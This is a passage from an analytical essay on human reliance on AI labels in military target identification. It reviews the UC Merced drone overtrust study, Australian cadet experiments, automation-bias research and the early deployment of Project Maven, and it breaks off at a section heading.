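One reason may be that the scores didn't reliably show which answers were wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this as the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). An increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the human-AI pair's accuracy relative to its better member. A crew needs scores that do well on this measure as well as being calibrated,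 because an AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.5.

Confidence can also determine who looks at a case. Deferral is a rule by which the machine passes uncertain cases to a person instead of labelling them. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, derived such a rule for sorting radar tracks into hostile and non-hostile. For each track, the machine computes

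referral index = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the person decides

and passes on the tracks with the highest index. The second term rises with the number of tracks the person already has, because busy people make more mistakes.

In the experiment, the penalty was 8 points for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile track. A person who followed the instructions perfectly would catch 87% of hostile tracks and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile. If the machine gives a track a 30% chance of being hostile, its best label is "non-hostile", with an expected loss of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points. The person's expected loss is about 0.7, so the index, which is the difference between the two, is 2.9 and the track is well worth passing to the person. At a 2% chance, the machine's expected loss is 0.24 and the person's is about 0.39, so the machine should keep the track.

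In simulations, the rule cut total costs by at least 15% compared with referring tracks at random. It also clearly beat random referral in a test with people, though only 14 participants provided usable data.

A force that wanted to protect civilians would penalise false alarms more heavily than misses, which the experiment did not do. It would also have to restrict what the machine may decide alone, because under this rule the machine labels every track it keeps, including the hostile ones. For vehicles on a road, it would be safer to let the software label them civilian on its own, but never military.

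Participants needed about 12 seconds per track. At that speed, a reviewer would take 28 minutes to check the 140 flags on the road, and judging whether a hazy truck is military probably takes longer. Deferring only low-confidence labels to the reviewer could reduce the load, but it depends on the machine assigning low confidence to the labels it gets wrong, because the reviewer would never see a wrong label with 90% confidence.

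### An "unknown" that blocks a strike

A third answer, "unknown", would be useful in fog. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue that military software should report two kinds of uncertainty. One arises when a picture resembles the training pictures but lacks the features that separate the categories, as with a plain truck that could belong to either side. The other arises when the picture is unlike anything in training.

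Suppose an enemy adopts a camouflage pattern that the classifier has never seen. The classifier would report high uncertainty due to its unfamiliarity with the pattern, so the analyst would know not to rely on its label. The researchers proposed this example but did not test it on crews.

Blocking the strike whenever either the software or the reviewer answers "unknown" gives the people in the vehicle the benefit of the doubt, in line with the Protocol's presumption of civilian status.

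Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so their results give a rough idea of how many true matches such a rule would miss. Their reviewers accepted between 8.5% and 21% of false matches but also rejected a third of the true ones. At the same rates on the road, between 8 and 20 civilian vehicles would remain marked as military, and 20 of the 50 military vehicles would go unrecognised. The rates may differ for vehicles, because the reviewers compared faces. They also saw three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have made them quicker to say "different". Still, a rule that protects civilians this well will probably let some military vehicles through. A crew can miss fewer of them by continuing to watch a blocked vehicle until the view improves.

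### A second sensor

All these procedures use only the information in the picture. A second sensor can add information and make the two judgements more independent, for instance if the software analyses thermal video while the reviewer looks at the ordinary picture. Steyvers and colleagues recommend AI advice that is as independent as possible from human judgement, but they gave people and networks the same pictures, so they did not test using different sensors to achieve this.

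Their formula shows the trade-off between the machine's accuracy and its correlation with the person. The person and machine from the earlier table who are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, are right 91.8% of the time as a pair. Switching the software to thermal video might lower its accuracy to 80%, since thermal images are better for detecting vehicles than for classifying them. The pair would then be right 93.7% of the time if the correlation fell to 0, but only 90.8% of the time, worse than before the switch, if it fell to 0.4.

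Giving each team member both pictures avoids that loss but may leave their errors correlated. Even if both sensors show a truck on the road, that does not confirm that the truck is a target.

### How to test a pair fairly

A fair evaluation tests the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same degraded images, using the procedure the crew would follow in practice. Without the first two results, nobody can tell whether the two together do better or worse than either alone. The evaluation should also test two people working without software, because a second analyst is the realistic alternative to the machine.

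Testers should count false positives separately from overall accuracy. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, labelling everything "civilian" would be 95% accurate, better than the pair whose reviewer defers to the software. Overall accuracy also treats a family car wrongly marked as military and a missed army truck as equal errors. Testers should report both kinds of error at each level of haze and with a realistic share of civilian traffic, since reviewers may behave differently when nearly every flag is false.

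The test also has to contain enough machine errors. Kokje and colleagues suspected that they had too few to detect some effects, because their software was wrong in only 7.5% of cases. If reviewers reject 76 of 95 false flags, the measured rejection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. On the same road, that range corresponds to between 11 and 27 civilian vehicles left marked as military. A few dozen foggy pictures would be too few to distinguish a good procedure from a mediocre one.

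Kargarnovin and colleagues call for longer studies in real working conditions, which would show whether reviewers become less careful after months of mostly correct labels. Buyers should compare products by how well the reviewer and the software perform together. Edakoth and colleagues tested four face-recognition programs of similar accuracy and found that the share of errors reviewers missed varied nearly twofold from program to program.

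## The UC Merced drone simulation, in which people followed random advice

In the example of the road with 1,000 vehicles, the reviewer yields to the software in 60% of disagreements. That rate was invented, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar one from a simulated drone mission. Each participant had a robot adviser that gave random advice. When the robot contradicted them, participants changed their answer more often than not, and their accuracy in those cases was about 20 percentage points lower than that of their first answers.

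### One trial, step by step

Colin Holbrook is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced. His team first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike had done, and asked them to take the task as seriously as possible. Participants were told that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so they could not avoid civilian deaths by never firing. The robot told them that it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were up to them. In a practice trial, it agreed with whatever they answered.

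Each participant then went through 12 trials with the same five steps:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed up in turn, for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick for "enemy" and four a tilde (~) for "ally", meaning friendly civilians.
2. One of the eight came back without its mark and stayed on the screen. The participant had to remember the mark, answer "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.
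3. The robot gave its opinion. It agreed in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right.
4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot repeated its agreement or its objection. The participant then either fired a missile, which set off an animation of the site exploding, or withdrew.

Nobody found out during the task whether an answer had been right.

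### Two experiments

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 students. About half had a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with them, and the rest saw the same robot projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults took part online, each with one of three on-screen robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
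| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers correct, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers correct, only where the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last two rows cover different sets of trials. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's press summary, applies the fall in accuracy to all final choices. But when the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed in those trials. If first answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed, final accuracy across all trials was about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. The summary also reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figure is the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer.

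On the same assumption, the figures imply that participants in the first experiment gave up 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken.

The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. If people had changed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have dropped from 65.0% to 44.8%. The paper reports a drop to 41.3%, which would mean that people were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones, but its statistical model finds the opposite. The reported accuracy and the model's finding could both be correct only if first answers were more than 75% accurate in trials where the robot disagreed, which is unlikely because it disagreed at random. The 41.3% figure probably warrants some caution, but the high rate of switching doesn't depend on it.

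### Who changed their minds

Participants who were less sure of their identification were more likely to change it when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, those who changed their identification had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, while those who kept it had started at 66. The averages in the second experiment were almost the same, at 50 and 67.

The effect of agreement was arguably more worrying. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though its advice was random. A second opinion like this adds no evidence, but it can push a crew towards the "reasonable certainty" that positive identification requires.

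People who thought the robot more intelligent switched more often. In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they and the robot could each do the task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). On average, participants gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, although their own first answers were right 65% of the time and the robot's advice was random. They gave these ratings after the simulation, so some people may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

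The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people switched their answers. In the first experiment, its physical presence made no difference. In the second, people switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that looked nothing like a person, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its answers in a text box. Of the three, the text box is most like the label on a drone operator's screen.

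Participants were more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. Based on the model's coefficients, the odds of changing an identification were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer was "enemy" as when it was "ally". For decisions about firing, the odds were more than twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm than by bad advice to hold back.

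This favors civilians, but the benefit may be small. Suppose the reviewer on the road with 1,000 vehicles yields in 54% of disagreements when the software labels a civilian vehicle military, and in 66% when it labels a military vehicle civilian, which gives roughly the same ratio of odds. About 60 civilian vehicles would then stay marked as military, compared with 65 if the reviewer yielded 60% of the time in both cases.

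### Was it unreasonable to yield?

Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust". They point out that people could have inferred that the robot was faulty from its frequent disagreement and its own warning, although this inference was harder to make than it may seem.

Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the robot is right is

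q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot is right 90% of the time, the robot has a 78% chance of being right when they disagree, so the person should always yield. If the robot is guessing, that chance falls to 28%, and the person should never yield. The right policy therefore depends on the robot's accuracy, which participants could judge only from its introduction.

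Participants could have counted how often the robot disagreed with them, but 12 trials provide little evidence. A robot that is right 90% of the time would contradict this person in about 32% of trials, or roughly four out of 12, while the actual robot did so in six. Six disagreements are only about 2.2 times as likely with a guessing robot as with the 90%-accurate one. Someone who initially thought the robot was four times as likely to be competent as to be guessing would still think it nearly twice as likely after the 12 trials. Participants who believed they were guessing would have learned nothing from the count, because even a perfect robot contradicts a guesser half the time.

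*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance as the probability of going with the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is what the 58.3% and 67.3% measure. The paper compares this with the reliance of a rational decision-maker who knows how accurate the person and the AI are. Because the robot's answers were random and the participants' first answers beat chance, a rational decision-maker's reliance would be close to zero. By this standard, the participants relied on the robot far too much.

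But the rational decision-maker knows the AI's accuracy, which the researchers hid from the participants. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish bad decisions caused by a false belief about that accuracy from bad decisions made despite a correct belief. The UC Merced result seems to come mostly from a false belief, given how people rated the robot.

Over-reliance is more commonly defined as accepting incorrect advice, without this separation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes it this way. By that definition, a participant who dropped a wrong answer because a random robot contradicted it did not over-rely, even though the advice was correct only by luck.

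If crews follow bad advice because they hold false beliefs about the software, showing them its measured accuracy on new pictures would help more than asking them to think harder. Those pictures should preferably be taken in the same weather and from the same angle as those they will see on missions. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the advice, but their participants had already recorded a first answer, with no time limit, and most still changed it.

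People's decisions after yielding to the advice are harder to defend. Once they had switched, their confidence averaged only 48 in the first experiment and 54 in the second, and they still had to decide whether to fire. A crew that unsure of a target has not reached reasonable certainty and should hold fire. The simulation discouraged holding fire by making every spared enemy a danger to civilians, and it had no "can't tell" option.

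### A faded memory and a picture that stays

Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to model real target identification. When the photograph of the building reappeared, it contained no evidence about who was inside, because it looked the same whether the building had been marked with a tick or a tilde. Participants had only a fading memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second to go on. A drone reviewer, by contrast, can look at a vehicle again, compare it with earlier footage or ask for another pass.

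This probably matters a great deal. Kahn and colleagues gave their West Point cadets, and a comparison group of 702 civilians, a task with evidence they could check. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an adversary's from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had a guide to these features and did five practice rounds in which they were given the correct answers. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, cadets switched to the algorithm's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong, and civilians in an estimated 18.2%. Some of those trials involved people who were already wrong and had no reason to switch, so the rates are not directly comparable with UC Merced's, but the gap between the two studies is large.

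Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, which would be serious under-reliance, but the figure seems inflated. It is a share of 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the team counted every easy round with an algorithm, including those where the algorithm and the cadet agreed. If so, cadets who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected the advice.

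People can follow wrong advice even with the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

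Wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists, even though they could look at the image and many were experts. The result may differ from that of the aircraft task because rating a mammogram takes more judgement than seeing whether a wing tapers. Identifying a canvas-covered truck in haze seems closer to rating a mammogram. The result is also relevant to the objection that UC Merced's participants were students and online volunteers. Trained drone crews would presumably do better, but, like the radiologists, they might still often give in to wrong advice.

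Real drone crews may also get little feedback, so the simulation's lack of it is less artificial than it looks. Feedback does seem to change how people treat a robot. de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu (2026) had 50 people hold conversations and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. People grew more suspicious when it made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. A human-like design might therefore gain slightly more trust at first but lose more once people notice mistakes.

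### Trust in the machine, or in any second opinion?

Every adviser in the UC Merced experiments was a robot, so the results can't show whether people trusted AI in particular or would have deferred to anyone who sounded sure.

Two later studies point towards the second explanation. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets switched at almost the same rate whether the advice supposedly came from an algorithm (6.5%) or a human analyst (6.1%). But they switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training.

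Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study shows how easily advice swayed the cadets, but not that it led them into error, because the dilemma had no correct answer.

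Holbrook's laboratory has since moved on to emergencies in virtual reality. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, more than half the participants in one study delayed leaving a dangerous building because a robot told them to stay. Unlike in the drone task, people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones.

Other military experiments have found that people distrust AI. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded that people may give an AI system's output no weight at all. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were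 more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky reads this as evidence against the common assumption that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, but warns that it is a single study. It does show that deference to machines isn't universal. But preferring human sources doesn't mean an officer can catch a machine's mistakes. An officer might approve fewer targets from the system than from human analysts and still approve most of the system's wrong ones.

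## The Australian cadet experiment, in which machine labels made no difference

In 2024, 81 Australian officer cadets decided whether to shoot at people on a screen, sometimes with labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software. Whether the labels were right or wrong made no measurable difference to the cadets' decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues therefore question whether soldiers will pay attention to military AI, as both its optimists and pessimists assume. The experiment is often relevant to under-reliance, but is weaker evidence than it first appears, because half of the labels were wrong.

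### Twelve clips and a simulated gun

The cadets, from the Australian Defence Force Academy, played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 m away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets were under orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

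In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin and approached a colleague, carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Every combination came in three versions, with correct, wrong or no labels. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person produced a weapon, and holding fire as correct if the person produced a camera or phone.

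According to the fuller report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the team had planned a single round. Fifty-four cadets watched sharp clips, and the labels had no effect. The researchers suspected that these cadets had seen the clips too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and showed them to another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

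### What did change the decisions

The researchers fitted a logistic model, which adds up a score *s* for each clip and turns it into a probability:

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each feature of the clip raises or lowers *s* by the amount in the table. A negative number means that the first option named lowered the chance of a correct decision. The standard error, in brackets, shows how much the estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the experiment with other cadets.

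| | Series 1, sharp | Series 1, blurred | Series 2, sharp | Series 2, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone, not a weapon | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Civilian clothes, not military | −0.27 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.21) | Not varied | Not varied |
| Man, not woman | Not varied | Not varied | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.34) |
| Correct label, not wrong | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
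| No label, not wrong | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

When a sharp clip in the first series shows a person in military clothes with a rifle and a wrong label, the score is about 2.7, which gives a 94% chance of a correct decision. Swapping the rifle for a camera subtracts 1.72 instead of adding it, which lowers the score to about −0.75 and the chance of a correct decision to 32%.

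The model estimates that about two-thirds of cadets would shoot this person for holding a camera when the footage is clear, and 80% would when it is blurred. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, and say they chose it because soldiers do come across unfamiliar objects.

About 31% of the shots cadets fired in the sharp clips, and 37% in the blurred ones, were apparently at someone without a weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead interpret these percentages as error rates in clips where shooting was correct, and conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. But that contradicts their own model, in which cadets did far better on clips showing rifles than on clips showing cameras. The percentages fit the model only if they are grouped by the cadet's decision.

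The other effects were smaller. Cadets made more mistakes when the person was a woman. The team also marks the effect of clothing as statistically significant in the sharp clips, although the estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

### What 81 cadets can and cannot rule out

None of the eight label effects was statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with many other effects.

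For correct labels in the sharp clips of the first series, the 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.41 to 0.41. Using the team's own method of converting these numbers into probabilities, replacing a wrong label with a correct one could have raised the share of correct decisions about the camera from 32% to 52%, or lowered it to 17%. In the blurred clips, the share could have gone from 20% to anywhere between 9% and 51%. The experiment could therefore have missed a great success, such as a label that stopped a third of the cadets from shooting an unarmed person.

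There was also weak evidence of an effect in the blurred clips, where cadets in the first series did worse with no label than with a wrong one (−0.55, standard error 0.31). Perhaps the box drew their eyes to the object even when the word beside it was wrong. But among eight label effects, one this large could easily arise by chance.

Pooling all the clips gives a more precise estimate. In the sharp clips, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. In the blurred clips, they did slightly worse with correct labels, at 69.4% against 72.2%. The report attributes these figures to the first series, but they probably cover every clip, because they average out to the overall accuracy for both series. If each kind of label appeared on a third of the clips, the 95% intervals for the difference are about −5 to +11 percentage points in the sharp clips and −15 to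 +9 in the blurred ones.

That does rule out deference on the scale of the UC Merced drone simulation. At the rates estimated for its first experiment, a participant would end up right about 91% of the time with a robot that was always right and 34% of the time with one that was always wrong, a gap of 57 points. The Australian experiment showed no gap close to that size.

A gap of 5 points could still matter to the people on the screen. The team would have needed roughly 1,200 clips with each kind of label, or about 300 cadets, to have a good chance of detecting a gap that size. The round with blurred clips, which is more relevant to fog, had 27 cadets.

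### Was it under-reliance?

Dobos and colleagues suggest that disregard for AI may be a real and persistent problem. But ignoring labels is under-reliance only if the labels deserve more weight, and these deserved almost none. By design, they were wrong as often as they were right, so a cadet who ignored them lost nothing on average.

The cadets didn't know the error rate in advance, but many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This was sensible, because the labels were wrong half the time. It would be a serious mistake with software that is right 95% of the time, and the experiment can't show whether cadets would have made it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting the labels' reliability at 80% in future tests.

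The camera clips are a partial exception. The cadets were right less than half the time on them, so following a label that was right half the time would have improved their accuracy. But to benefit, a cadet would have had to know which clips were difficult, and most cadets felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong.

Better evidence of under-reliance comes from medicine. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares professionals doing a dermatology task with non-experts doing an art task. When the professionals were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks differed, so expertise may not explain all of the difference. Still, because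 the professionals also resisted good advice, their resistance to bad advice is weaker evidence of discernment.

In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. An armed force that tested its reviewers only on the software's errors would therefore give its best marks to some people who ignore the software. On the example road with 1,000 vehicles, a reviewer who ignored the software misidentified twice as many civilian vehicles as the software did.

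### Why the cadets and the UC Merced participants behaved so differently

Dobos and colleagues offer the briefing as one explanation, since it warned cadets that labels could be wrong. It can't be the whole explanation, because the UC Merced robot also told participants that it could make mistakes, and they still followed it in most disagreements. The Australian warning may have been stronger because it was part of a ten-minute briefing that covered the limits of AI target recognition, whereas the robot mentioned that it could make mistakes while introducing itself as a partner.

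A more convincing reason is what people could see while deciding. The cadets had the person, the object and the label on screen together, so they could check the label against the image. At UC Merced, participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a mark. A cadet who saw the word "rifle" beside an obvious phone would know the software had made an error. The UC Merced participants had no such chance to notice errors, so they could keep trusting the robot through all 12 trials even though its answers were random.

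The difference in confidence supports the same conclusion. The UC Merced participants started out unsure, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, whereas the cadets were overwhelmingly confident.

Training probably helped the cadets, but they were not experienced gunners. About 72% were fully familiar with the Red Card, which lists the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire, and about half had taken a course in military ethics. Only ten of the 81 had operated a remote weapon, and four had combat experience.

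The cadets may also have needed the labels less because they had 20 seconds to watch each clip, which some complained was too long. UC Merced participants saw each marked picture only briefly, though they had no time limit for answering.

The two experiments also applied different amounts of pressure. The robot voiced each objection twice, whereas the cadets just saw a label beside an object. But this can explain at most part of the difference in results, since UC Merced participants yielded almost as often to the text box as to the robot.

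These differences occurred together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A direct test would show the same cadets the same clips, but remove the picture before the decision in half of the clips.

### Nine thousand people and a partly hidden aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that varied how much people could see. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later used at West Point. The West Point study took its civilian comparison group from this sample. Participants identified ten aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, and in most rounds they could change their answer after receiving advice that was randomly right or wrong.

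In the harder rounds, which obscured more of the aircraft, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after advice from an algorithm and 4.1 points more likely after advice from a human. People relied slightly more on advice from either source when their view was worse, though tiredness may account for some of the increase because the harder rounds always came last.

Overall, people switched in 23% of rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher UC Merced rates because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the person. If the adviser disagreed about half the time and hardly anyone switched after agreement, people switched in roughly 45% of disagreements.

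Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI using an index that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People at the bottom of the index switched to the algorithm's answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

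Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of that curve is based on few people. Half of the advice was right, so people who switched less often did not necessarily judge better. The result for people who did badly in practice is more useful. When they had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, the share who ended up with the right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This modestly supports teaching an armed force's reviewers how the software works, though people with more AI background may also differ in other ways.

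Skill at the task also affected how often people switched to the algorithm's answer. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The West Point cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the matched civilians got 52%. The cadets followed wrong advice less often even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a reviewer who can tell the aircraft apart has less need to defer to the algorithm.

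Participants who trusted AI more than average switched noticeably more often when they read that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing. This information made little difference to those who trusted AI less. Publishing a classifier's test results might therefore have the least effect on the reviewers who are most likely to ignore the classifier.

### Cadets who distrusted the robot and followed it anyway

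People's stated trust is a poor guide to how they act. In the field study by Tossell and colleagues, the 62 US cadets changed their answers to the wartime dilemma about as often after a robot's first recommendation (49%) as after a human's (48%).

Yet the cadets wrote about the two advisers differently. Several who had worked with the robot objected that a computer program can't understand morality, and one called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Those with a human adviser might call him an idiot, but they didn't question whether he was capable of moral reasoning. As a group, the cadets with a robot were openly suspicious of it, but they changed their positions as much as those with a human adviser.

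The study has no group that answered the question again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. It also didn't compare three months of teamwork with a brief acquaintance, and Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what the long collaboration contributed. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets had nothing to check the advice against, which makes it more like the UC Merced task than the Australian one.

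The Australian cadets showed the opposite mismatch: they reported being influenced by the labels, but their accuracy showed no sign of it. In the blurred clips, 38% said correct labels had influenced them positively and 45% said wrong labels had influenced them negatively, both higher than in the sharp clips. Asking crews how much they rely on their software is therefore no substitute for measuring how it affects their decisions.

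### What to expect in fog

A drone reviewer in fog has less to check a label against, which should make the situation more like the UC Merced experiment. The harder aircraft rounds and the Australian cadets' own accounts support this. But the cadets' decisions in blurred clips don't, and neither does *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers), in which people classifying deliberately degraded pictures showed no automation bias.

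These results would be consistent if what matters is how much people believe they can see. The UC Merced participants knew they had half forgotten the mark. The cadets who watched blurred clips made more mistakes than those who watched sharp ones but were more confident in their decisions, so the blur had apparently removed detail without making them feel they were missing anything.

If that is right, light haze and thick fog could cause opposite failures. Light haze hides small markings first, so a reviewer expecting a military convoy may still feel sure and dismiss a correct "civilian" label, as the cadets might have dismissed a correct "camera". In thick fog, the reviewer knows that they can't see and may accept whatever label the software gives. No experiment has yet tested this with vehicles. A test would need trained reviewers, several measured levels of haze and labels about as accurate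 as real software's, and it would have to record each reviewer's confidence before showing the label.

In light haze, warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes could even do harm, because it would encourage them to trust their own eyesight when it is already unreliable. A display of the current visibility and how often people have misidentified trucks in similar conditions would help them more. In thick fog, no display can give reviewers an independent view of the truck, so an "unknown" should still block the strike.

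## Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven, the US programme that applies image recognition to surveillance footage, was first used in combat in December 2017. Its record should be better evidence than experiments with invented labels, because it involves real software, strikes and deaths, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved Maven. Much of what outsiders know comes from one book, *Project Maven* (2026) by the journalist Katrina Manson, and from articles that draw on it.

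### What the software marks and what people decide

"Maven" refers to both a set of computer-vision algorithms and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. The algorithms find objects such as vehicles, aircraft and people in drone and satellite images. The platform puts the results on a map with other intelligence, including radar readings, phone locations and social media posts. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue.

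*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment unit, uses the platform. The software highlights images, and intelligence analysts review them. Decision-makers choose targets from what the analysts pass on, the chain of command approves or refuses each strike, and a firing unit carries out the approved ones. Analysts then examine the damage.

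How carefully people do their part is harder to establish. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may reflect automation bias or careful review of excellent software, since either would lead the officer to accept nearly everything. Telling them apart would require counting how many of the software's mistakes the officer accepted.

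### From Somalia to the whole military

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 after seeing a demonstration in which a start-up's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in drone video. Work wanted the software in the field by the end of the year, and the team met the deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special operations forces, in the same month.

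The operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that, according to Kraus, it "may as well have been in a closet". A Maven contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom everyone watching the video had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Disconnecting software with that record isn't obviously under-reliance, because every wrong box takes attention away from the video. But the person in the bushes shows why software that is mostly wrong can still be worth having, if people can dismiss a wrong box in a second and nobody acts on a box alone.

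Maven then spread quickly, reaching more than 60 sites by the end of 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google, an early partner, declined to renew its contract after employees protested, and Palantir's platform gradually became the centre of the project. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the Ukrainians "points of interest", as many as 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

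### Reported accuracy, and what it leaves out

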